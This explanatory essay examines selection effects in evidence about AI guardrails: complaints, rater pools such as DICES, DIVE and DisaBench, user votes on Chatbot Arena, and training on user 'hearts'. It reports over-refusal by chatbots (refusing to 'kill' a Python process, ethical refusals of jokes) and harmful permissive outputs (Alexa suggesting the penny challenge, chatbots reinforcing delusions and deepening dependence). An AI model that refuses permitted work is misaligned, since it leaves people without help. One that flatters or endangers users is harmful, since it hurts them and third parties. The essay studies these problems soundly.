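# Who objects to AI guardrails and who is harmed without them: selection effects in the evidence

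## Why complaints and harms come from different people

A guardrail is any measure that restricts what an AI system will say or do. The companies that build chatbots and voice assistants train some guardrails into the model and add others around it, such as an image filter or a switch that passes a distressed user to a more cautious model. A few are close to absolute, such as Anthropic's "hard constraints" for its Claude models, one of which is that Claude should never give significant help to a bioweapons attack. Most are more modest. For example, a homework app might explain fermentation to a twelve-year-old but refuse to give a recipe for home-brewed cider.

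Developers and regulators must decide how strict to make guardrails, and they rely partly on evidence from users who rate answers, customers who complain, and families who sue. These people are not a representative sample of everyone affected by a guardrail or the lack of one.

### Refusals and permissive outputs

A refusal is a response that openly or in effect declines the user's request. If someone asks how many ibuprofen tablets are safe in a day and the chatbot replies that it cannot give medical advice, that is an open refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of safety training, told its human evaluators to count a response as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. By that rule, three friendly paragraphs about talking to a pharmacist are also a refusal if they never give a number, though the user may not notice that the chatbot declined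 to answer.

An over-refusal is a refusal of an acceptable request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking "How to kill a python process", which means stopping a program. A model with strong training against violent requests may refuse because of the word "kill". People disagree about which requests are acceptable. *Blind Refusal* (2026) objects that the usual tests count a refusal as false only when the request is safe. That leaves out a tenant who wants help getting around a housing policy that discriminates against families. The request involves breaking a rule, though arguably one that nobody should enforce.

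Refusals are a small share of ordinary traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that three models refused 2.3%, 2.7% and 4.3% of 100,000 English prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so these figures are not over-refusal rates. Still, a service that wrongly refuses 1% of a million requests makes 10,000 mistakes.

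A permissive output is a response that a stricter guardrail would have blocked or changed. Most permissive outputs hurt nobody, and many are exactly what the user needed, but some are dangerous. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children, discusses a case in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa encouraged a child to try a "penny challenge" that meant touching a live electrical outlet. In its document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) describes requests for harmful instructions as "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm".

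### Reports that are missing for a reason

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the chance of appearing in the data depends on the thing being measured. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives examples of why medical data go missing. A laboratory result may be missing because somebody dropped the test tube, which has nothing to do with the patient. Blood pressure readings may be missing more often for younger people, whose pressure tends to be lower. The raw average is then too high, but a researcher who knows everyone's age can correct for it. Data "missing not at random" are harder to correct. People with high blood pressure may get headaches that make them skip the appointment, so the readings most likely to be missing are the high ones.

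Some gaps in reports of harm from AI can be corrected, and others cannot. If teenagers filed fewer reports than adults, an analyst could give each teenager's report more weight. This correction fails when the most badly hurt are the least able to report, because the reports that would need extra weight do not exist. The analyst cannot tell from the reports alone which situation applies, and needs outside knowledge. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* makes the same point about hospital records. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of a public database of AI incidents, warns that accumulated reports typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur.

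### The arithmetic of reporting rates

If n people have a problem and a fraction r of them report it, there are n × r reports. The ratio of reports between two problems therefore equals the ratio of people affected only if people report both problems at the same rate.

In an invented example, 50,000 people meet an unwarranted refusal in one month and 2% of them complain, which makes 1,000 complaints. In the same month, 500 people suffer serious harm from permissive outputs and 1% of them report it, which makes 5 reports. Complaints about refusals outnumber reports of harm by 200 to 1, although the people who met unwarranted refusals outnumber those who were seriously harmed by only 100 to 1.

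Comparing the two problems requires weighing severity as well as counting cases, because a serious injury is worse than a refusal. Suppose one serious harm is as bad as 200 refusals. The 500 harms are then equivalent to 100,000 refusals, so permissive outputs do twice as much damage as the 50,000 actual refusals. Applying the same weight to the reports, which cover 1,000 refusals and 5 harms, would make the two problems look equally bad.

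| One serious harm weighs as much as | Worse problem, counting everyone affected | Worse problem, counting only reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20 refusals | Refusals, 5 to 1 | Refusals, 10 to 1 |
| 100 refusals | Equal | Refusals, 2 to 1 |
| 150 refusals | Permissive outputs, 1.5 to 1 | Refusals, 1.3 to 1 |
| 200 refusals | Permissive outputs, 2 to 1 | Equal |
| 1,000 refusals | Permissive outputs, 10 to 1 | Permissive outputs, 5 to 1 |

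For any weight between 100 and 200, the reports get the direction of the gap wrong. Outside that range, they get the direction right but exaggerate or understate the gap's size. The range widens quickly as harmed people report less often: if only one in a thousand reported, it would run from 100 to 2,000. The reports can also overstate harm. If 10% of the harmed reported, perhaps because families sued and newspapers covered their cases, there would be 50 reports of harm, and serious harm would look five times as common relative to refusals as it was. The weight is a moral judgement that can't be derived from counts, and a single weight is crude, since some refusals waste a few seconds and others leave a person in danger without help.

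Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, give a version of this reasoning that works when nobody knows the exact rates. They try to identify groups that a system harms more than average, using only reports and the make-up of the population. The report-to-incidence ratio is the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. If a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then its risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the group faces at least 1.4 times the average risk.

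The result can show that a group that reports often suffers more harm, but not that a group that reports rarely is safe. A group that faces four times the average risk but is only a fifth as likely to report harm would file 0.8 times its proportionate share of reports (4 × 0.2) and look slightly safer than everyone else. False reports also complicate the evidence, since a user whose dangerous request the system rightly refused may complain as loudly as the programmer with the Python process. Dai and colleagues point out that the reports do not directly reveal the rates of true and false reporting.

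### Why harmed people stay silent

Users who have died cannot report harm themselves. The collection by Jiao and colleagues includes the case of a fourteen-year-old who spent months in a relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI, a companion service, and then died by suicide. Such a case becomes known only through a proxy reporter, meaning a relative, clinician, lawyer or journalist who reports harm on the person's behalf. If no proxy both knows about the chatbot and suspects it contributed to the death, the case is missing from the evidence.

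Some people harmed by chatbots do not complain because they do not know that anything is wrong. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief, the user becomes more certain, and the chatbot then agrees even more. A person in that loop may feel that only the chatbot understands them. Two of the psychiatrists who wrote the paper had seen similar dynamics in British clinics, in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Acute illness of this kind can also leave a person unable to report harm. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how common the loop is. It proposes a central reporting scheme, modelled on Britain's "yellow card" system for drug side effects, that would be open to teachers and therapists as well as users, so that someone other than the patient could report a problem.

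Users don't have to be deluded to be unaware that they have been harmed. Dai and colleagues observe that a person whom a system has treated badly may not realise it until they can compare their experience with other people's. Gradual harm is even harder to recognise. When dependence builds up over months, no single event prompts a complaint, and by the time the damage is plain the user may have forgotten or deleted the conversations. People who do understand what happened may be too ashamed to report it, because they would have to tell a stranger about the sexual images, the breakdown or the foolish investment.

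Children face several of these obstacles at once. Jiao and colleagues note that the harmed child is often not the party who accepted the terms, set up the system or can seek redress. They drew their cases from public sources such as regulators' actions, lawsuits and journalism, so harms to children typically entered the record through an adult or an institution. Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 cases, but the researchers caution that this ranking reflects what becomes public. Slow harms are the most likely to be missing. Dependency and subtle persuasion, they argue, accumulate in private and rarely produce an event that anyone could report. The researchers coded no incidents as desensitisation, although their codebook had a category for it.

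Some people harmed by an AI system never used it. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, ran photographs of female classmates through an app that generates fake nudes and passed the results around. The girls were third-party victims, people harmed by someone else's use of an AI system. They had no account with the app and no output to rate, so they were an absent population in its user feedback. An absent population is a group of people affected by a system who have little or no chance of appearing in a given source of data.

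### Harm spread thinly

A harm can also be large in total but too small for any one person to pursue. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. Such a harm can be missed at every stage from detection to entry in a database.

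The classic explanation for this kind of silence comes from economics. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued against the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act together to further it. In a large group, each member can reason that their own effort will make no noticeable difference, and that they will enjoy the result anyway if others succeed. So each leaves the work to the rest, even when they all agree on the goal and would gain from reaching it. The exceptions are small groups, groups that can compel their members, and groups that offer a separate reward to those who take part. The book closes with the "forgotten groups" who "suffer in silence", among them migrant farm workers and consumers. Later writers often restate the argument as a contrast between concentrated and diffuse interests, but Olson's own contrast is between small groups and large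 or "latent" ones.

Suppose a chatbot's bad advice about rental deposits costs 100,000 tenants $10 each. Together they lose $1 million, but if complaining takes an hour, hardly any of them will bother. A business that loses $50,000 because a guardrail blocks its product will call the developer the same day.

Olson's logic does not automatically favour objectors, however. People who meet an over-refusal are also a large group, and most of them lose very little. They differ from people who are harmed in how easily they can complain. Olson remarks in a footnote that people who would never give time or money to a political party may still vote for it, at least when it is not raining, because they ignore the effort when it is below a certain threshold. Pressing a thumbs-down button seconds after an irritating refusal falls below that threshold, but tracing a lost deposit to a conversation last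 spring does not. Olson also acknowledges that the theory offers little insight into groups that campaign on behalf of others, so it does little to explain why a bereaved parent fights for a safeguard that can no longer help their own child.

### Why wrongly refused people stay silent

Most users who meet an over-refusal can simply leave, which is easier than complaining. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People dissatisfied with a firm or other organisation can stop dealing with it (exit) or try to change it by speaking up (voice). The possibility of exit makes a firm take complaints more seriously, but it also reduces their number, since customers who might have complained leave instead. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to the book, adds that voice is often harder and more stressful than exit, and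 that some people have neither option.

A nurse who cannot get a dosage from one chatbot can ask another within a minute. The first company may later notice that the nurse has stopped visiting, but it will not learn that a refusal was the reason. Partial exits are even harder to see. *Extending the Hirschman Model*, a paper on consumer behaviour, argues that exit and voice leave out responses such as avoidance and holding a grudge. A user who keeps the subscription but never again asks the chatbot a medical question is one example of avoidance. Other users blame their own wording, or assume an evasive answer is the best the system can do. A few have good reason to keep quiet. The tenant with the discriminatory landlord, for example, can hardly protest in public without revealing the plan to break the rule.

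Exit protects the nurse. It does nothing for the girls in Almendralejo, who could not leave a service they had never joined.

### Objectors and people at risk

An objector is anyone who complains about a guardrail, publicly or privately. Permissive outputs put some objectors at risk of serious harm but not others, and the same is true of people who don't object.

| | At risk from permissive outputs | Not at risk from them |
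|---|---|---|
| **Objects to the guardrail** | A lonely user who depends on a companion chatbot and protests when it becomes more cautious | A programmer who posts a screenshot of a refusal to "kill" a process |
| **Silent** | A patient in a manic episode who believes the chatbot is helping; a schoolgirl in a fake nude image | A nurse who gets no answer about a dose and switches to another chatbot |

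Complaints about guardrails come from the top row, which includes people at risk as well as capable adults like the programmer, whom the guardrail merely annoys. The lonely user, for example, may be right that the cautious model is worse company, and the change may itself hurt, even though the older model was deepening a dependence the user could not see. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined the Keep4o campaign against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o and found that 37% of the posts that gave a reason cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. The paper drew no conclusions about the mental state of individual users, so the number of campaigners who were themselves at risk is unknown.

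## Paid raters who judge what is unsafe

Besides collecting complaints, developers pay a pool of raters to judge whether a model's answers or images are good or safe. A rater can flag a dangerous answer that its recipient would never have reported, so ratings are a useful check on complaints. But the developer chooses the raters, and it often cannot or should not hire the people most at risk.

### How ratings shape a model

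During training, raters label answers as safe or unsafe, and the developer teaches the model to imitate the safe ones. Raters also pick the better of two answers. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. Raters also label the test sets that developers use to check a finished model. Ordinary users, whom nobody selects as raters, vote on answers too.

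*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) warns that quirks in how raters use a rating scale can carry over into training and make a model refuse harmless requests. If raters mark every mention of a knife as harmful, for example, the chatbot may learn to refuse cooks' questions about knives.

Some raters are trained to apply a written policy and answer only "safe" or "unsafe". Others are crowd workers who give their own opinion, often on a scale. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues noted in *DICES Dataset* (2023) that most rating tasks use only three to five people per conversation.

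### Who gets into the pool

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) wanted varied opinions on AI-generated images for *Whose View of Safety?*, so they used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to hire similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. The final pool had 637 raters, all adults in the United States or Britain who spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community college education. They also needed a Prolific approval rating of at least 95 and had to have opted in to studies with harmful content.

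There are good reasons for most of these rules. Nobody should pay a thirteen-year-old to look at violent or sexual images, and showing them to someone in a mental health crisis could make the crisis worse. But the rules also keep these people's judgements out of the data. Although no rule explicitly bars people in crisis, few of them are likely to volunteer to view disturbing material and then pass the attention checks.

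Skipping has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The researchers hid each image until the rater chose to see it, and raters could skip any image they did not want to judge. If the most upset raters skip most often, the average rating understates how upsetting the images are.

Translating a rulebook for raters does not by itself bring in people who speak other languages. In *DisaBench*, which uses only English prompts to test how chatbots treat disabled people, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) point out that "handicapped" is offensive in English although French officials use the equivalent word. A rater working from a translated English rulebook could therefore flag an ordinary French sentence.

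### How much raters disagree

DICES was an early attempt to measure disagreement about chatbot safety. Aroyo and colleagues used conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the larger set, DICES-990, 173 raters (93 in India and 80 in the United States) judged 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. For the smaller set, DICES-350, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers discarded the work of 19 of these raters as unreliable, for example because they had rushed or given every conversation the same label.

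In-house safety experts also judged the smaller set and disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The reverse happened in 4%. A developer that replaced these experts with a majority vote would have labeled far more conversations safe.

The study by Rastogi and colleagues produced a dataset called DIVE, in which raters judged 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. Each rater scored about 50 images on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for harm to themselves and once for harm to other people.

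| Raters | Mean harm to self | Mean harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

The differences between groups are statistically significant but modest. If one man and one woman rate an image for harm to self, the woman gives the higher score with a probability of about 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, the figure is 0.57. Raters within the same group also disagreed a great deal. Overall agreement was 0.24, on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

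Rastogi and colleagues also simulated a developer using only five raters per image. They drew five people from one group and five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 images in the bias category, pools of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would probably have passed. That is about 6% of the images, a small share but enough to matter to the people depicted.

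With images, experts were often more lenient than the diverse pool. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on these ratings, found that 25% of the images were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to the diverse pool. This is partly because of how the researchers picked the images. They started from a public contest in which people submitted images they considered unsafe, and gave priority to those that had divided the experts. Images that the submitter and all five experts had called unsafe made up 44% of the contest's collection but less than 6% of DIVE. The experts would have looked stricter on an ordinary sample from the contest.

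### Harm to self and harm to others

All the groups in the table rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *Just a strange pic*. They used the same 637 raters and 1,000 images as DIVE, so their paper is a further analysis of those ratings, not an independent confirmation. Its averages are slightly lower than DIVE's (0.77 instead of 0.85 for men), probably because the two papers processed the data differently.

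The gap between the two scores was 0.34 points for White raters and 0.14 for Black raters, and it was smaller for women than for men. Women and Black raters were more sensitive to harmful images in general, not just to the many that showed women or people of colour. To test whether raters were reacting to pictures of their own group, the researchers removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images and compared men and women again. The difference barely changed. The difference between White raters and everyone else also barely changed when they removed images about race and nationality.

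It is unclear whether raters agreed more about harm to self or harm to others. The paper's text reports more agreement about harm to self, but its agreement scores, where higher means more agreement, are 0.568 for harm to self and 0.658 for harm to others. The differences between groups in the table are also narrower for harm to others, which suggests more agreement there.

Even if raters agreed on what was unsafe for others, they could still be wrong. The form did not say who the "others" were, so one rater may have pictured the general public and another a child. For one prompt that contained a racial slur against Black people, every Black rater called the resulting image safe and every other rater called it unsafe.

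The written comments also have a selection effect. Raters had the option to explain their scores, and a third of them never did. The 14% who commented on more than 20 images wrote at least 35% of the comments. A developer who read the comments to learn what raters cared about would hear disproportionately from the minority who commented often.

### When a 3 does not mean the same thing

Averaging scores assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way. Mishra and colleagues tested this on the DIVE ratings and on 107,620 online comments that other people had rated for toxicity. They checked whether a reference verdict was more likely to be "unsafe" as a group's scores rose, so that a 3 signalled something worse than a 2, and whether the group scored unsafe items higher than safe ones. A group can do well on one test and badly on the other.

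Judged against trained raters' verdicts on the images, Latinx and East Asian raters did worst at ordering the images by score but about as well as others at separating unsafe images from safe ones. For these groups, which side of a cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe" a score falls on may be more informative than the exact number.

The results changed when the reference was the opinion of all the other crowd raters, with Black raters doing worst on both tests. A group that notices something the majority misses will also score badly against the majority, so this result doesn't show that Black raters judge poorly. Mishra and colleagues advise developers to inspect the disputed items and warn against using the measure to exclude a group.

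### Raters who know the harm first-hand

A developer can also look for raters with experience of the harm in question. For DisaBench, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft held workshops with more than 100 disabled people to find out how chatbots had failed them. They then gave 175 prompts to three models, which produced 525 responses. Four raters with lived experience of disability labelled the responses, with two raters for each. In one example, a blind user asks how to fry an egg, and the model tells them to touch the hot pan. In a less obvious example, a user with agoraphobia, a fear of leaving safe places, receives a list of everything that could go wrong outdoors.

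The two raters gave the same verdict on 382 of the 525 responses, or 73%. That sounds high, but most responses were harmless, so two people labelling at random would often agree as well. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The published counts imply that about 26.4% of the individual labels were "harmful". Two raters who applied that label at random at the same rate would both choose it 7% of the time (0.264 × 0.264) and both choose "safe" 54% of the time (0.736 × 0.736), so they would agree on 61% of responses. The real raters' agreement was 12 percentage points higher, out of a possible 39, so kappa is about 0.3. Kim and colleagues report an average of 0.31, with a range from 0.10 to 0.72. Agreement was lowest,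 at 0.09, on responses that might express pity for disabled people or glorify them.

A fifth rater decided the 143 disputed cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, and did not overturn any verdict on which the other raters had agreed. The reported harm rate rose from 17.5% to 23.6%, but the two figures cover different sets of responses. The first is 67 harmful responses out of the 382 on which the raters agreed, and the second is 124 out of all 525.

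Of the 525 responses, 13% were harmful if both raters had to agree, and 40% if one rater's objection was enough. The fifth rater was an expert in red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) but had no lived experience of disability. This rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the case, so 23.6% may be too low. Two automatic filters caught only 1% and 2% of the responses that the human raters had labelled harmful.

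A low kappa shows that raters disagree, but not why. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* distinguishes between rater mistakes, vague policies, and differences in values. Better training may help with mistakes, and clearer wording may help with vague policies. But if disabled people themselves differ over what counts as pity, someone has to decide whose view the model should follow.

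### Reweighting a pool to match the population

To correct for a group that is underrepresented in the rater pool, an analyst can weight each member's answer by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a phone call asking them to move their savings is probably from their bank, and 100 raters judge the answer. In this invented example, only 20 of the raters are 50 or older, although that age group makes up half the population.

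| Age of raters | Number | Say "unsafe" | Weight of each | Weighted number | Weighted "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 80 | 32 | 0.625 | 50 | 20 |
| 50 and over | 20 | 16 | 2.5 | 50 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | | 100 | 60 |

Weighting the raters raises the share who call the answer unsafe from 48% to 60%, so the answer fails instead of passing. The individual ratings are unchanged, but older raters, who were more worried about the call, now count in proportion to their numbers in the population.

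The correction makes the result depend heavily on 20 people. The weighted pool is about as informative as 64 equally weighted raters, by a standard formula (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights). The problem is much worse with the usual handful of raters. In a pool of four younger people and one older person, the older person's vote would count as much as the other four combined.

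The analyst also has to choose which population to match. For a homework app, that could be the children who use it, their parents, or everyone in the country, and each choice could produce a different verdict.

### What reweighting cannot fix

Reweighting cannot add a group with no members in the pool, because the formula divides by the group's share of the pool, which is zero. DIVE has this problem with children. Some of its images depict children, but no child rated those images, so Wang and colleagues could not compare children's ratings with adults'. Statistical methods that use information from outside the pool can sometimes help.

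Some researchers have asked AI models to answer on behalf of particular groups. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of survey answers and similar data. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, where 100 means a perfect prediction of how a group's answers divide and 0 means no better than assuming an even split. Larger models generally did better, so current ones may score higher. But a developer can check a simulated group only against that group's real answers, which are missing for an absent population.

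A representative pool of raters can still overlook a minority if the majority decides. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that 16% of the world's population has a significant disability. If every disabled rater in such a pool called an answer unsafe and nobody else did, the answer would pass by 84% to 16%. Protecting such a group requires a different rule, such as reporting its members' ratings separately.

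Matching raters to a demographic group also doesn't guarantee that they have relevant experience. Women in the pool, for example, may never have been targeted with fake nude images. Demographic labels can also be crude: DIVE's "East Asian" group included people who had described themselves as Middle Eastern, and its "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians. *PluriHarms*, a study of 15,000 harm ratings from 100 people, found that education and experience of toxicity helped to explain why raters disagreed. A pool balanced by age, gender and ethnicity may not be balanced by education or experience of toxicity, and DIVE's entry rules excluded people with little formal education.

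Even the most experienced rater sees only part of a user's interaction with a chatbot. Raters in DICES judged the chatbot's last reply and could read the few turns before it, but could not see what the user did afterwards. A warm reply to a lonely person may look kind, but a rater who sees five turns cannot know whether it is one of thousands that slowly draw the person away from their friends.

Raters cannot see what follows a refusal either, and safety forms may not require them to consider it. The DICES questions cover harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, but not whether the chatbot wrongly withheld help. If it refused to tell a frightened parent whether a child's fever was dangerous, a rater could truthfully answer "no" to every question, and the reply would count as safe.

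### Experts or a representative sample

There are good reasons to leave some of these judgements to trained experts. Most people cannot tell whether instructions for making a poison would work, or whether a dose is lethal. If an answer could help someone attack a city, asking a representative sample of residents how harmful it seems is a poor way to measure the danger. An expert can learn from past cases and consider victims who are not among the people asked. Good guidelines may also protect minorities better than a majority vote does. Black raters' scores matched the crowd's verdicts less well than any other group's did, but this was not true when scores were compared with trained raters' verdicts. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to marginalised groups more fully.

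The DICES result, in which experts flagged many conversations that the crowd passed, is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. On the rating form, "unsafe" included promoting a brand or taking a political side, so some of the disputed replies may not have endangered anyone. Wang and colleagues add that safety reviews in industry also consider legal liability, and that the party at risk is sometimes the company.

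Experts also have blind spots, which seem to depend on the type of harm. In their 2024 report, Rastogi and colleagues found that experts often called images violent when the diverse pool did not, but passed many images that the pool considered biased. DisaBench's red-teaming expert also missed some of the subtler harms. The effects of training and background are hard to separate because the DIVE researchers did not know their experts' age, gender or ethnicity.

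A developer could divide the work accordingly, with chemists judging answers about poisons and blind people judging cooking advice for blind people. It is harder to decide which group is right when groups disagree. These studies compared raters with one another and did not check whether anyone was later hurt.

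## Votes and ratings from users

Paid raters can judge whether an answer looks safe, but they usually cannot tell whether it solved the user's problem. Users often can, so developers also collect explicit feedback, meaning ratings that users choose to give, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a vote between two answers. This feedback costs little to collect and comes from the product's customers. But most answers get no rating, and users who do give one are usually judging their own satisfaction soon after reading the answer.

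### How often users give feedback

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold on a reply to mark it with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Hearts alone can't distinguish an unmarked reply that delighted a user from one that hurt a user.

Written feedback is also uncommon. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which slightly under 4% contained feedback, some of it as brief as "wrong". This figure is not directly comparable with the Meta figure, which counts single messages rather than whole conversations.

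Users seldom press a rating button, but the feedback rate is much higher if rephrasing a question counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations message by message and counted corrections, repeated requests and requests for clarification. By that definition, more than half of users' messages in the later parts of long conversations contained feedback, and little of it was positive.

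### Who gives feedback, and why others don't

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. More than three quarters were under 35, and 63% were men. Daily users were more likely than others to press the thumbs buttons, and people who had already used AI or data science tools were more likely to write comments. The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. The respondents were early adopters, recruited partly through technical forums, so the survey cannot show how common these traits are among everyone who gives feedback.

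Cooper and Zafiroglu also point out that only people who use ChatGPT can rate it, which excludes third-party victims who do not use it. Users also could not revise a rating after learning more, so someone who gave investment advice a thumbs up could not withdraw it after losing the money months later.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about why they give chatbots so little useful feedback. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding and research. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, mostly asked simpler questions. When an answer was bad, the interviewees tended to ask again (one blamed "sheer laziness"), start a new chat, try another chatbot or fix the answer themselves. Four of the five less experienced users did not know they could give feedback.

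The researchers identified four barriers to feedback: the chatbot loses track of the goal and the user gives up on correcting it; users struggle to put the problem into words; they give too little detail; and checking an answer takes effort, so some people rely on what one interviewee called a "gut check". The last barrier matters most for safety, because a user who has not checked a dose cannot give it a thumbs down for being wrong. In a second study, 20 people gave more and better feedback when the interface helped them express it, so some of the missing feedback is due to interface design.

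### The refusal penalty in Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used these votes to measure how people react to refusals. Of the 57,477 comparisons in the dataset, Pasch kept the 49,938 in which the user had sent only one prompt, so that each vote was about a single pair of answers.

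To find the refusals, Pasch first searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", then labelled 3,500 responses by hand. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or morality, and a technical refusal cites a limitation such as having no access to live prices. Pasch put responses that stated a concern or limitation but still attempted the task into separate categories. Pasch then trained a language model on these labels to classify the whole dataset. Its labels matched the hand labels on 88% of the responses held back for testing.

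| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Some refusals competed against another refusal, which made them more likely to win. Against normal answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time, technical refusals 13%, and answers with an ethical warning 27%. Longer ethical refusals won more often than short ones, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives.

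The penalty was milder when the request was plainly sensitive. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as hate, violence and illegal activity. Refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% when the tool flagged the prompt, compared with 7% and 55% when it did not. For requests involving illegal activity, the win rate was 15%. Part of this difference may arise because the rival model is more likely to refuse an obviously dangerous request too, which leaves fewer normal answers for the refusal to lose to, rather than because users approve of the refusal.

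The penalty may also reflect real over-refusal. The tool left 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals unflagged, and those unflagged prompts often involved lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games. A user whose request for a joke is refused on ethical grounds has good reason to vote for the other model. But the tool can miss subtler problems, so some unflagged prompts may be harmful.

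### What a vote leaves out

An arena vote records which answer the user preferred at that moment. It does not measure how the answer affected other people or what happened to the user later. If a man asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing, he will probably vote for the model that explains it, and she has no vote. Someone who asks for an extreme diet may be delighted with the plan but become ill two months later. In both cases, a refusal could lose the vote even if it were the better response.

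The voters are also unusual because they visit the arena to compare models. Liu and colleagues note that its conversations contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than everyday use. A refusal may annoy someone testing a model's limits more than someone looking for a recipe. It may also matter less to the tester, who did not need the answer.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs from 15 models to study whether refusals drive people away, which votes do not show. A chatbot's output is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, using only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. Some models appeared in two collections of logs, and 13 combinations of model and collection had enough data. In seven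 of these, users were clearly less likely to send another message after a refusal, by 3 to 17 percentage points, while the other six showed no clear effect.

In one of those six, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Kireyev attributes this to users who kept retrying the refused request, so continuing does not necessarily mean that a user is satisfied.

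Refusals can also change which model people choose. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted a discrete choice model to votes from LMArena. This method estimates what people value from their choices, assuming that they pick the option they value most. The choices were whether to send a safe or risky prompt and which model's answer to prefer, given that a model might refuse.

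The study found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares than open-source models but refused more often. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could therefore increase the proprietary companies' market share. The result also suggests that a strict developer may send some risky requests to a competitor without preventing the harm. The developer would see the votes it lost but not the consequences of the competitor's answers.

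### How ratings enter training

Ratings can shape a model directly. Han and colleagues describe how they trained a version of Meta's chatbot to earn more hearts:

1. They chose the signal. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active again in the second week, and the link was stronger than for thumbs up.
2. They collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. A reply with a heart got the label 1, and a reply without one got the label 0. They deliberately over-represented hearts, which made up 10% of the examples.
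3. They trained a reward model on these examples to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart.
4. They had the chatbot write four replies to a prompt, and trained it towards the one that the reward model scored highest. Two other reward models, trained on the judgements of paid annotators, scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.
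5. They assigned real users to the three versions at random and counted hearts over at least a million prompts for each.
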